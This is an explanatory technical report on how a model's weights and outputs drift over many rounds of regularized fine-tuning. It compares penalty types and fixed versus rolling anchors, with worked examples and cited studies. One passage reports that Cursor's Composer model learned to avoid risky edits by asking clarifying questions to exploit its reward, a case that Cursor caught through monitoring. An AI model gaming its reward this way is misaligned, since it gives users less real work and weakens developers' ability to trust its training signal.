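# How drift accumulates over many rounds of regularized fine-tuning

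## Repeated fine-tuning and the penalties that limit it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. A developer adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it outputs) until it does better on a smaller set of new examples. Most language models go through several rounds of fine-tuning before release, and some go through many more afterwards as developers add tasks, update facts or train on user feedback.

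Any round of fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. A common precaution is to add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. This limits how far the model can move in a single round, but whether it limits the total change over fifty rounds depends largely on which earlier version is used.

### One cycle and a sequence of them

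A cycle is one round of fine-tuning on new data, starting from the model the previous round produced. The model's weights are θ, and the original model's weights are θ₀. In cycle t, the developer starts from θₜ₋₁, gathers new data, defines a loss Lₜ(θ) that falls as the model does better on that data, and lowers the loss in many small steps. The developer saves the result as the checkpoint θₜ. There are T cycles in total.

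Some developers adjust every weight, while others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The low rank restricts the directions in which one cycle can move the model, but not how far the model can move. If a developer merges each addition into the weights before the next cycle, each new addition can also move the model in new directions.

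Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described such a sequence in a deployed product. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion receives 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0, so making a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The training method needs samples from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint to users and collect new samples. In September 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate.

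By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a full cycle: collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turn them into reward signals, update all the weights, run the new version through a set of evaluations to look for significant regressions, and deploy it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours. At that pace thirty days would hold 144 cycles, though the company claims the pace only as its fastest. (Composer itself has moved on since: *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, covers version 2.5.)

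The same post describes a small unwanted change. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that editing rates were starting to fall and changed the reward. All of this is the developer's own account, and the post mentions no penalty on change and no reference model. The safeguard it describes is the check before release, which guards against an update worse than the previous version. A decline too small to count as a regression in one cycle could pass such a check many times in a row.

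### Three penalties

The model, or stored set of weights, that a penalty pulls the trained model towards is its anchor. Write a for the anchor's weights. The simplest penalty adds their squared distance to the loss:

Lₜ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − a‖²

Here ‖θ − a‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula's weakness is that it treats every weight alike, even though some matter a great deal to what the model already does and others hardly matter.

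Fisher information, F, supplies a measure of how much each one matters. It expresses how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in a weight. To compute it for weight i, one draws outputs from the model, takes the slope of each output's log-probability with respect to that weight, squares it and averages. Consider a model with a single weight θ that answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Its Fisher information works out at p(1 − p). At θ = 0 the model says "yes" half the time and F is 0.25. At θ = 4.6 it says "yes" 99% of the time and F is about 0.01. Now raise the weight by 0.5 in both cases. The first model's probability goes from 50% to 62%, the second's from 99% to 99.4%. The same step in weight space has very different effects, and F records the difference in advance. The second penalty uses it as a weighting:

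Lₜ(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

With λ = 1, the step of 0.5 costs the first model 0.031 and the second 0.0012.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on this idea. In their basic setting a network learns task A, ends at weights θ_A, and then learns task B without access to A's data. EWC minimizes

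L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,i)²

with F computed on task A. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiffer where the weight mattered more to A. The justification is Bayesian. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the weights given both datasets equals the log-likelihood of B's data plus the log-probability of the weights given A's data, up to a constant. So everything the network needs to keep about A sits in that second term. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on θ_A whose precision, weight by weight, is F. The replacement is reasonable close to θ_A, where F matches the curvature of the loss, and it ignores interactions between weights.

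They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a different fixed scrambling of the pixels for each task. Plain training on task B quickly ruined performance on A. The unweighted squared distance preserved A much better, but it destroyed the network's plasticity, its ability to learn a new task, so the network could not learn B properly. With EWC, the network learned B and still performed well on A. They also found that their importance estimates, F, understated how much some weights mattered. In a network that had learned an Atari game, random changes to weights that were irrelevant according to F should have done no harm, but they hurt the score as much as changes that should have had a small effect.

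The third penalty ignores the weights and compares outputs. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log (q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when the two agree. If the anchor answers "yes" half the time and the trained model 90% of the time, then KL(trained ‖ anchor) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the direction matters. For the one-weight model above, the move from 50% to 62% costs 0.030 nats, almost exactly the 0.031 of the Fisher-weighted penalty. This is no coincidence: for small changes the KL divergence is approximately half the Fisher-weighted squared distance, and the two come apart as the changes grow. As a training objective, with π for the distribution over outputs, the KL penalty reads

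Lₜ(θ) + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_a)

averaged over the prompts in training. On other prompts it constrains the model only indirectly.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL divergence as part of the model's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Training at this scale has to estimate the divergence from samples. The report explains that a popular estimator has low variance while the two models are close but extremely high variance once they diverge, so Cursor uses the plain average of log-ratios instead. The report gives the penalty's formula without naming the model used as p. The choice of that model is a detail in a single run, but over a long sequence of runs it may matter more than the value of β.

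### Three anchors

In the first cycle there is only one candidate, θ₀. From the second cycle on the developer has to choose.

A fixed anchor keeps θ₀ as the reference in every cycle, so the penalty acts on the total distance from θ₀ however many cycles have passed. But it penalizes both unwanted deviations and changes the model was meant to learn in earlier cycles. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this within a single round in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They fine-tuned language models of about 3 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with a KL penalty towards the starting model, and tracked scores for refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and similar traits. The scores moved by 4.68 percentage points on average without the penalty and by 2.29 at β = 0.5, with improvements shrinking as well as damage. It remains unclear how much a model can still learn over many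 cycles with a fixed anchor and a penalty of constant strength.

A rolling anchor is the newest checkpoint, θₜ₋₁, replaced after every cycle. The penalty starts each cycle at zero, so the model isn't penalized for keeping what it has already learned. θ₀ no longer appears in the objective. The deviations might cancel or level off, or each cycle might start from the last one's deviation and add to it, which is the ratchet effect.

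The stiffness of an accumulated penalty is the sum of the importance estimates from every task so far, which is how EWC extends beyond two tasks. The penalty protects old tasks in proportion to their number, and it can only get stiffer unless something makes it decay. It is unclear how many tasks the network can learn before it loses so much plasticity that it can hardly learn the next.

Replay is another remedy, and it doesn't need an anchor. It mixes stored examples from earlier training into the current cycle, so damage to old tasks raises the loss. This requires keeping the old data and having permission to use it.

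### Drift and forgetting

Drift is the distance between the current model and the original one, and the term is unclear unless the kind of distance is specified. Drift in weights is ‖θₜ − θ₀‖. Drift in outputs is a divergence between the two models' output distributions on specified inputs. Drift in behaviour is a change in a measured score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Drift can be harmless or even intended, whereas forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks after the model learns later ones.

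A network's weights can change a lot without the network forgetting anything, because many settings of the weights give the same performance. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) makes this precise for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. One training step on a new task changes the output on an old input by at most the learning rate, times the size of the new task's error signal, times the overlap between the features of the old input and those of the new data. If there is no overlap, the network forgets nothing, however much the last layer's weights change.

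Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. They did this once with evolution strategies, which average random changes to all weights according to the reward each change earns, and once with GRPO, a standard gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Neither run had a KL penalty. Both reached similar accuracy on the tasks, but the evolution strategies run ended at a distance of 173.00 from the original weights, compared with 1.84 for GRPO.

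| | Distance from original weights | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| Evolution strategies, after four tasks | 173.00 | 73.8% | 81.9% |
| GRPO, after four tasks | 1.84 | 78.3% | 78.4% |

The model whose weights moved 94 times as far lost some general knowledge and got better at following instructions. The model that barely moved gained some general knowledge but got worse at following instructions. Its IFEval score fell by 3.3 points during the last task, while its distance grew only from 1.65 to 1.84. Differences of one or two points on such benchmarks may be noise. Even so, if distance in weights were a good guide to how much a model loses, a 94-fold difference in distance should have produced a clearer difference in scores.

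A model can also stop showing a behaviour while keeping most of what supports it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but they could still interpret them until orders of magnitude more training had passed. This second loss came from accumulated noise in the updates, and a pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented it. The scaling they report implies that halving the learning rate should double the time to the first loss and quadruple the time to the second. Testing only a network's outputs early in such a run would wrongly suggest that it had lost the deleted rules entirely.

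Distance in outputs predicts forgetting better than distance in weights, though how much better is in dispute. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a small image classifier on one task and measured its accuracy on another. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's inputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The Fisher-weighted distance in weights accounted for 58%, and the sum of absolute weight changes for 34%. In language models, KL accounted for only 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets (about 27% of the variation, if the relationship is linear), and in some cases a larger divergence went with less forgetting. KL looks like the best single measure these studies tried, but a rough one in language models.

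Behaviour needs to be measured separately. Elcock and colleagues found that some scores, including sycophancy, worsened early in fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further from their starting point. A recovered test score is therefore weak evidence that the model has returned to its original state. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) adds that behavioural drift has a direction as well as a size, since the same total change can affect different behaviours.

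The reference point matters as much as the unit. After each task, Hoy and colleagues measured KL divergence from the model just before that task and from the original model. In this report, "drift" means only the divergence from the original model, which can be large after many tasks even if the divergence over each task is small.

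## How small deviations add up over a sequence

Suppose each cycle moves a model by 0.01 nats of KL divergence from the previous checkpoint. After fifty cycles, its divergence from the original could be close to zero, half a nat or, by one estimate, 25 nats. The result depends on how much the cycles push in the same direction, and the calculation is the same for every training method.

### Step costs and cross terms

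The identity behind these figures comes from Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. They use it for single optimizer steps within one round of fine-tuning, but their proof makes no assumption about what produced the steps, so it covers whole cycles as well. Let δₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁ be the change in weights during cycle t. Let F be the Fisher information matrix of the original model, and write

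⟨u, v⟩_F = uᵀFv and ‖v‖²_F = ⟨v, v⟩_F

for the inner product and squared length that F defines. (If F is diagonal, ‖v‖²_F is the Fisher-weighted sum of squares from EWC.) The displacement from θ₀ after cycle t is the displacement before it plus δₜ. Expanding the square gives

½‖θₜ − θ₀‖²_F = ½‖θₜ₋₁ − θ₀‖²_F + ½‖δₜ‖²_F + ⟨δₜ, θₜ₋₁ − θ₀⟩_F

Adding this up over all cycles, the intermediate distances cancel:

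½‖θ_T − θ₀‖²_F = Σₜ ½‖δₜ‖²_F + Σₜ ⟨δₜ, θₜ₋₁ − θ₀⟩_F

The first sum adds up the drift from each cycle measured alone, and the second contains the cross terms. A cross term is positive if the cycle continues in the direction the model has already moved, zero if it moves at a right angle to that direction, and negative if it turns back. Because θₜ₋₁ − θ₀ is the sum of the earlier steps, the cross terms expand into one term for every pair of cycles. Fifty cycles give 50 single-cycle terms and 1,225 pairs, so the pairs can dominate the total.

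The left-hand side is exactly a KL divergence under a strong assumption. Rostami and colleagues represent each checkpoint by a Gaussian distribution over weights, centred at θₜ, and give every Gaussian the same precision matrix (the inverse covariance), which is F at the original model. All the terms in the Gaussian KL formula except the quadratic one then cancel.

Relating a divergence between distributions over weights to drift in outputs requires the approximation from the previous section, that for small changes the KL divergence between two models' outputs is about half the Fisher-weighted squared distance between their weights. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this: the set of possible outputs must not depend on the weights, and the log-probabilities must be smooth near θ₀. The error is then at most Mr³/6, where r is the length of the weight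 change and M bounds the average third derivative of the divergence in that neighbourhood. If fifty cycles each move the weights by the same amount in the same direction, the quadratic term grows 2,500-fold and the limit on the error 125,000-fold, so an approximation that is very accurate for one cycle can be useless for the whole sequence.

### Fifty cycles of 0.01 nats

If ½‖δₜ‖²_F = ε in every cycle, each step has length √(2ε). When all T steps point the same way, their lengths add up to T√(2ε), so the total drift, defined as half the squared length of the combined step, is T²ε. When every pair of steps is orthogonal, the cross terms vanish and the total drift is Tε. When each step exactly reverses the last, the model is back at θ₀ after every even number of cycles. Rostami and colleagues express this range as an alignment factor κ, the ratio of the total drift to the sum of the drifts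 from each step, which runs from 0 to T and equals 1 for orthogonal steps.

Real sequences presumably fall in between. If c is the average cosine between pairs of steps (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), the total is ε[T + T(T − 1)c].

| Pattern of steps | Total | Total for T = 50, ε = 0.01 | Allowance per cycle for a total of 0.5 nats over 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | T²ε | 25 nats | 0.0002 nats |
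| Average cosine of 0.1 | ε[T + 0.1T(T − 1)] | 2.95 nats | 0.0017 nats |
| All mutually orthogonal | Tε | 0.5 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Each reverses the last | 0 for even T | 0 | no limit |

The second row matters most in practice. A cosine of 0.1 is close to orthogonal, but over fifty cycles it produces almost six times the orthogonal total. An average cosine of 0.02 is enough to double the orthogonal total. Such an average can arise when every step contains a small part common to all cycles and the rest is unrelated from cycle to cycle. The common part's contribution to the total grows as T², while the contribution from the rest grows as T. At c = 0.1, the common part contributes more from the tenth cycle on. A reward with a slight constant bias could produce such a part, while random variation in each cycle's data would mostly go into the rest.

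The 25-nat figure can greatly overstate the change in outputs. In the one-weight yes/no model from the previous section, starting at θ = 0, a step of 0.283 produces a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Fifty such steps bring the weight to 14.1, where the quadratic form gives 25 nats and the model outputs "yes" almost every time. The true KL(trained ‖ original) is about 0.69 nats, since it can't exceed log 2 in this model. The T² law is accurate near the start of such a path but becomes inaccurate far along it.

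### From a total to an allowance per cycle

To keep the total drift within D over T cycles, each cycle can drift by at most D/T² in the worst case, or D/T if the steps are orthogonal. The limits can also differ between cycles. In the worst case the square roots add, so the limits εₜ must satisfy Σ√εₜ ≤ √D. If the sequence has no planned end, the worst-case limits must shrink towards zero.

The two rules can allow very different amounts of divergence per cycle. At Composer's fastest pace, thirty days would fit 144 cycles. A total of 0.5 nats would then allow each cycle 0.0035 nats under the orthogonal rule and 0.000024 under the worst-case rule. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* reports 0.113 nats for ordinary full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 300,000 chemistry examples, and 0.048 nats for LoRA. The worst-case allowance would therefore leave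 room for very little learning per cycle. A penalty doesn't enforce an allowance by itself, so the developer has to measure the divergence after each cycle and adjust β or stop early.

Jung and colleagues make it easier to judge how large D should be by converting it into a limit on the probability of unwanted outputs. For any set of unwanted outputs chosen for each prompt, such as toxic replies, Pinsker's inequality limits the average increase in their probability to √(D/2). A total of 0.5 nats therefore allows an increase of up to 50 percentage points, which offers little protection. Guaranteeing an increase of no more than 5 points requires a D of at most 0.005 nats. Over fifty cycles, that is 0.0001 nats per cycle if the steps are orthogonal and 0.000002 in the worst case. The actual increase may be far smaller than these limits. However, the limits apply to the average over a reference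 set of prompts, so the increase on a few of those prompts could be larger.

A limit on drift in nats does not determine which abilities get worse. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* also trained Qwen3-8B on translation and tracked its average score for mathematics, coding and general reasoning, which started at 42.2. LoRA moved the model by 0.11 nats, and the score fell to 34.5. Training only the bottom four and top eight layers moved it by 0.12 nats, and the score was 42.3.

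### Why a limit on each step is a weak limit on the total

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. KL divergence doesn't, because it behaves like a squared distance. Two steps of length 1 in a straight line cover a length of 2, so the squared distance is 1 for each step but 4 for both together. Between Gaussians with the same precision matrix, the square root of the divergence does obey the inequality, so two steps with a divergence of ε each can add up to at most 4ε.

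Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, drop the assumption of a shared precision matrix and find the largest possible divergence after two steps. For small steps it is ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), which is again 4ε when the steps are equal. An earlier proof had only established a bound of 8ε. The excess over this formula grows with step size. Two steps of 0.01 nats can yield 0.043, two of 0.1 can yield 0.50, and two of 1 can yield 8.1. In the worst case, the three Gaussians share a mean and differ only in their spread along one axis, which each step changes in the same direction.

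Language models don't produce Gaussian outputs, and there is no such bound for output distributions in general, because some outputs can be very rare. For example, the original model might give a certain reply once in a billion times. One cycle raises the reply's probability to 0.1%, a divergence of 0.013 nats from the original model. The next raises it to 1%, a divergence of 0.014 nats from the model before it. The divergence from the original is now 0.15 nats, more than five times the sum of the two steps and well beyond the Gaussian worst case.

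Differences in probability obey the triangle inequality, which gives a limit that holds for any model. A cycle of at most ε nats can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most √(ε/2) on average over the prompts, so T cycles can change it by at most T√(ε/2). At 0.01 nats per cycle, the limit is about 7 percentage points after one cycle and exceeds 100 after fifteen, at which point it no longer restricts the change.

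### Measuring from the last checkpoint or from the original

*Drift-Constrained Optimization* gives another reason to treat divergence from the last checkpoint and divergence from the original model separately. The divergence between consecutive models is approximately ½δₜᵀF(θₜ₋₁)δₜ, where δₜ is the parameter update and F is the Fisher information matrix. Because F changes during training, equal divergences at different times need not correspond to equal displacements. Divergence from the original model is always measured from θ₀, using the same matrix F(θ₀).

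The yes/no model shows how far the two measurements can differ. If each cycle raises the share of "yes" as far as a limit of 0.01 nats on KL(new ‖ previous) allows, the share goes from 50% to 57% in the first cycle, to 64% in the second, and reaches 99.7% in the tenth. The ten stepwise divergences sum to 0.10 nats, while KL(new ‖ original) is 0.67 nats. If the same limit had applied to KL(new ‖ original), the share could not have risen above 57%.

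Over the same ten cycles, the steps in the weight itself get longer because Fisher information (F) falls from 0.25 to about 0.017 by the start of the last cycle, so the same penalty allows a larger change. Rostami and colleagues account for this with a constant γ̄, the largest ratio of F at the original model to F at the current one along any step. If each of T cycles has a penalty of ε, measured with the current F, the quadratic distance from the original is at most γ̄T²ε. Here γ̄ is about 14, so even T²ε isn't a safe upper limit when a developer measures each step's penalty with the current F.

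The order of the two models in the KL divergence also starts to matter. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* calls KL(new ‖ original) the reverse KL and KL(original ‖ new) the anchored KL. Reverse KL is high when the new model produces outputs that were rare under the original. Anchored KL is high when the new model has stopped producing outputs that used to be common. For small changes around θ₀ the two are about equal, but after the ten cycles above the reverse KL is 0.67 nats and the anchored KL is about 2.3. If the model then stopped answering "no" entirely, the reverse KL would level off at 0.69, while the anchored KL would grow without limit. Reinforcement learning mostly uses the reverse form because developers can estimate it from the current model's own samples. Late in a long sequence, the anchored form seems better for detecting lost abilities.

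### How aligned successive updates are

Few researchers have measured the cosines on which all of this depends, and most of the available figures concern something slightly different.

Within a single run, updates clearly don't cancel. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that KL from the initial model rises monotonically during reinforcement learning, and *Drift-Constrained Optimization* found the same for Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on science questions. But steady growth is compatible with both T and T². Rostami and colleagues measured the direction of updates while fine-tuning a small image model on four tasks, and found average cosines of 0.87 to 0.89 between consecutive optimizer steps. They conclude that κ is above 1 in fine-tuning. That is probably right within a run, but the optimizer may account for much of this similarity. They used AdamW, which bases each step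 on a running average of recent gradients. At its usual setting of 0.9, consecutive averages would have a cosine of about 0.9 even if the gradients were unrelated. This effect does not carry over to a new cycle that starts with a fresh optimizer.

The evidence suggests that updates are less aligned across tasks. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) compares the spaces in which two stages of training change a weight matrix. The angle between these spaces is small for different stages of pretraining, but in some layers the updates for two successive tasks are nearly orthogonal. That would favour growth in proportion to T, at least in those layers. The paper also links these nearly orthogonal updates to lost performance on the first task, so orthogonality doesn't prevent harm.

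*ACLArena* (2026) comes closest to studying a sequence of cycles. It trains Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning in four domains in turn and compares each checkpoint's total displacement from the base model. The checkpoint after training on search has a cosine of 0.22 with the earlier mathematics checkpoint and about 0.57 with the two later ones. Later displacements include the earlier ones, so the cosines would be positive even if every round were orthogonal to the rest, and they don't show that the rounds pushed in the same direction. If the rounds were orthogonal, a cosine of 0.22 would mean that the total displacement grew about 4.5-fold during the search round.

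All these comparisons also use ordinary geometry in weight space, while the cross terms depend on alignment weighted by F, so two updates at right angles in weight space can still push the outputs the same way. A developer who keeps every checkpoint could compute κ directly by dividing the Fisher-weighted squared distance from θ₀ to θ_T by the sum of the squared steps, weighted the same way. Published values for sequences of whole cycles are hard to find.

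## Anchoring each cycle to the previous checkpoint

For a model with a single weight, the sequence of cycles has an exact solution that doesn't require guessing how well successive updates align. This makes it easy to compare a rolling anchor with a fixed one on the same data. In this section, drift means distance in weights.

### One weight, two anchors

Let the task loss be ½h(θ − c)². It is lowest at c, the task's optimum, and its curvature h determines how steeply it rises on either side. The developer adds the penalty (λ/2)(θ − a)², where a is the anchor, and trains until the sum stops falling. At that point the slope is zero, so h(θ − c) + λ(θ − a) = 0, which gives

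θ = ρa + (1 − ρ)c, with ρ = λ/(h + λ)

The trained weight is a weighted average of the anchor and the optimum. With a fixed anchor, a is θ₀ in every cycle:

θₜ = ρθ₀ + (1 − ρ)c

The number of cycles doesn't appear on the right-hand side. With a rolling anchor, a is the last checkpoint:

θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)c

Subtracting c from both sides shows that each cycle multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by ρ, so θₜ = c + ρᵗ(θ₀ − c).

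With h = 1 and λ = 9, ρ is 0.9. If the original weight is 0 and the task optimum is 1, the fixed anchor holds the weight at 0.1 in every cycle. The rolling anchor also gives 0.1 after one cycle, but 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after fifty. This is the simplest form of the ratchet effect. The penalty is equally strong in every cycle, but the weight still ends up almost where it would have gone without a penalty.

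Raising λ slows this down. At λ = 99, each cycle closes 1% of the remaining gap instead of 10%, so the weight takes 69 cycles rather than 7 to get halfway. The weight still converges to 1, because the rolling penalty changes only how fast it gets there. A fixed anchor at λ = 99 would hold the weight at 0.01.

At λ = 9, the rolling penalties add up to 0.24 over the full distance from 0 to 1. A single penalty on that distance would be 4.5, nineteen times as much. Raising λ further hardly changes the rolling total, because the steps get shorter as the penalty gets stronger. However large λ is, the total never exceeds h/4, or 0.25 here. That is half the initial task loss, so the total penalty is always smaller than the task loss removed by reaching 1.

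A developer who watches only the distance from the previous checkpoint would see it fall from 0.1 in the first cycle to 0.039 in the tenth and 0.0006 in the fiftieth. The checkpoints are converging, as these distances suggest, but they are converging to the task's optimum.

Real models have many weights, and the loss has different curvature in different directions, so each direction has its own ρ. At λ = 9, the weights move halfway to the optimum in one cycle along a direction with curvature 9, but take 624 cycles to do so along one with curvature 0.01. A rolling penalty can therefore limit drift in flat directions for longer than most sequences last, while the weights nearly reach the optimum in steep directions within a few cycles.

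### When the data change from cycle to cycle

So far every cycle has had the same optimum. Four other patterns give quite different results.

Suppose first that the loss is Lₜ(θ) = −gθ, which has a constant slope and no optimum. Minimizing it with the penalty moves the weight g/λ beyond the anchor. With a fixed anchor, the drift is g/λ after any number of cycles, whereas with a rolling anchor it is Tg/λ after T cycles and grows without limit. A loss with a very distant optimum produces nearly the same drift in the early cycles, because its slope hardly changes over that range.

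If the push is instead random and independent between cycles, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the typical drift under a rolling anchor is σ√T/λ. This still grows without limit, but much more slowly. As in the previous section, if the push also has a small constant part μ, the drift from that bias eventually exceeds the drift from noise. This happens once T exceeds (σ/μ)², so a bias one fifth the size of the noise dominates after 25 cycles. The threshold doesn't depend on λ, because a stronger rolling penalty reduces both kinds of drift by the same factor.

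Optima scattered around a common centre are more benign. Unrolling the recursion gives

θ_T = ρᵀθ₀ + (1 − ρ) Σₜ ρᵀ⁻ᵗ cₜ

This is a moving average of the optima in which recent cycles count most. It can't leave the range spanned by θ₀ and the optima, so the drift stays bounded. If the optima have a standard deviation of s, the weight eventually fluctuates around their centre with a standard deviation of s√(h/(h + 2λ)). But if the centre is far from θ₀, the weight first moves there, as it moved to 1 in the original example.

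The optimum can also move with the model when each cycle's data come from users of the current checkpoint, as they do at Cursor. If the optimum is a distance d ahead of the last checkpoint in every cycle, a rolling anchor lets the weight advance by (1 − ρ)d per cycle indefinitely, while a fixed anchor limits its total advance to dh/λ.

| Pattern (h = 1, λ = 9, θ₀ = 0) | Rolling anchor, after 50 cycles | Fixed anchor, after 50 cycles |
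|---|---|---|
| Same optimum, at 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Constant gradient, g = 1 | 5.6 | 0.11 |
| Random gradients, σ = 1 | 0.79 (typical) | 0.11 (typical) |
| Optima scattered around 0, s = 1 | 0.23 (typical) | 0.10 (typical) |
| Optimum always 1 ahead of the model | 5.0 | 0.11 |

Distance from the original model can be used to distinguish a constant gradient from random ones. Between cycle 10 and cycle 40, it quadruples under a constant gradient, doubles under random gradients, and hardly changes if the optima scatter around θ₀. The distance between consecutive checkpoints is no help here, since its typical size stays the same under both constant and random gradients.

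### Harmful drift and ordinary learning

The recursion is the same whether or not the developer wants the model to end up at c. If c is where the model ought to be, anchoring to the previous checkpoint lets it learn in small steps, and a fixed anchor causes trouble by holding the weight at 0.1. To let the weight reach 0.9 with a fixed anchor, the developer would have to lower λ to 1/9. A single cycle of bad data could then move the weight 90% of the way to a wrong optimum.

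A rolling anchor protects better against an error that occurs only once. At λ = 9, one bad cycle moves the weight a tenth of the way to the wrong place, and 22 normal cycles afterwards shrink the effect to a tenth of its initial size. A rolling anchor also gives a developer who checks the model against the original every few cycles time to notice a slowly accumulating error before the model has drifted far.

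Rolling anchors offer little protection against errors that recur. Suppose the reward in every cycle slightly favours the wrong behaviour, as Composer's did with clarifying questions. A fixed anchor would limit the resulting error to a constant size, whereas a rolling anchor only delays it. The same applies when the training data contain nothing about an ability the original model had. If the loss doesn't rise in any cycle when that ability deteriorates, small changes that weaken it can accumulate, and the penalty doesn't counteract the accumulated change because its centre has moved with the model.

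Drift is guaranteed to stay limited if the tasks are jointly realizable, meaning that a single set of weights solves every task in the sequence perfectly. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein et al., 2025) studies linear regression tasks under this assumption, with no penalty and with training to convergence on each task. Each cycle then projects the weights onto the set of exact solutions for the current task. Because the shared solution belongs to every such set, a projection can't move the weights further from it. By the triangle inequality, the drift can never exceed twice the distance from θ₀ to the shared solution. Adding a rolling penalty doesn't change this conclusion. But the shared solution is only known to be good for the tasks in the sequence, so bounded drift could still damage an ability that none of them tests.

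### The proximal-point method

Specialists in optimization have used the rolling update for decades, and for them its indifference to the starting point is an advantage. The proximal operator of a function f takes a point x to the minimizer of

f(y) + (1/2η) ‖y − x‖²

over all y. With η = 1/λ this is exactly one cycle with a rolling anchor. The proximal-point method applies the operator again and again to the same function. The penalty makes each subproblem easier to solve, and since its centre moves every time, it doesn't distort the final answer. For convex functions that have a minimum, the method converges to a minimizer for any fixed λ.

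If f is smooth, the update also takes the form

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (1/λ)∇f(θₜ)

This is a gradient step that uses the slope at the end of the step instead of at the start. In the example, the slope of the task loss at 0.1 is −0.9, and dividing its magnitude by λ = 9 gives the first step of 0.1. A sequence of such steps can converge only to a point where the slope of f is zero, and λ does not affect where that point is.

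Cai and Diakonikolas (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods and Applications in Continual Learning*, extend this to a model that revisits several tasks in a repeating order. Each task has a convex loss, and the model takes one proximal step per task, starting from wherever the last one left it. The tasks need not share an optimum. If λ is large enough, which for smooth losses means larger than the number of tasks times their greatest curvature, the weights approach the minimizer of the average loss. θ₀ enters their guarantee only through its distance from that minimizer, which affects how many passes the method needs. (The convergence rates belong with the other bounds on forgetting.)

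When tasks conflict, λ influences where the model ends up. Suppose training alternates between two tasks with optima at 1 and −1. At h = 1 and λ = 9, the weight ends up alternating between 0.053 and −0.053, close to the minimizer of the average loss at 0. At λ = 1 it alternates between 0.33 and −0.33, and without a penalty it reaches each optimum in turn. Cai and Diakonikolas describe the same trade-off, in which a weak penalty lets the model fit the current task and forget the others, while a strong one limits forgetting but may reduce plasticity.

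In this example, the rolling anchor produces less drift than the fixed one, which would let the weight swing between 0.1 and −0.1. This is because each cycle with a rolling anchor has to undo the previous cycle's change before making its own progress. If the optima were at 3 and 1, the rolling anchor would take the weight to about 2, while the fixed anchor would keep it between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Few steps instead of a penalty

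A sequence can have a rolling anchor without any penalty in the objective. If each cycle starts from the previous checkpoint and takes only a few gradient steps, the model doesn't move far from that checkpoint.

In the one-weight model, a gradient step of size γ multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − γh, and N steps multiply it by (1 − γh)ᴺ. This factor corresponds to ρ. A single step with γ = 0.1 gives ρ = 0.9 exactly. Ten steps with γ = 0.01 give 0.904, the same as a penalty with λ ≈ 9.5. As a rule of thumb, N small steps of size γ act like a penalty of strength 1/(Nγ).

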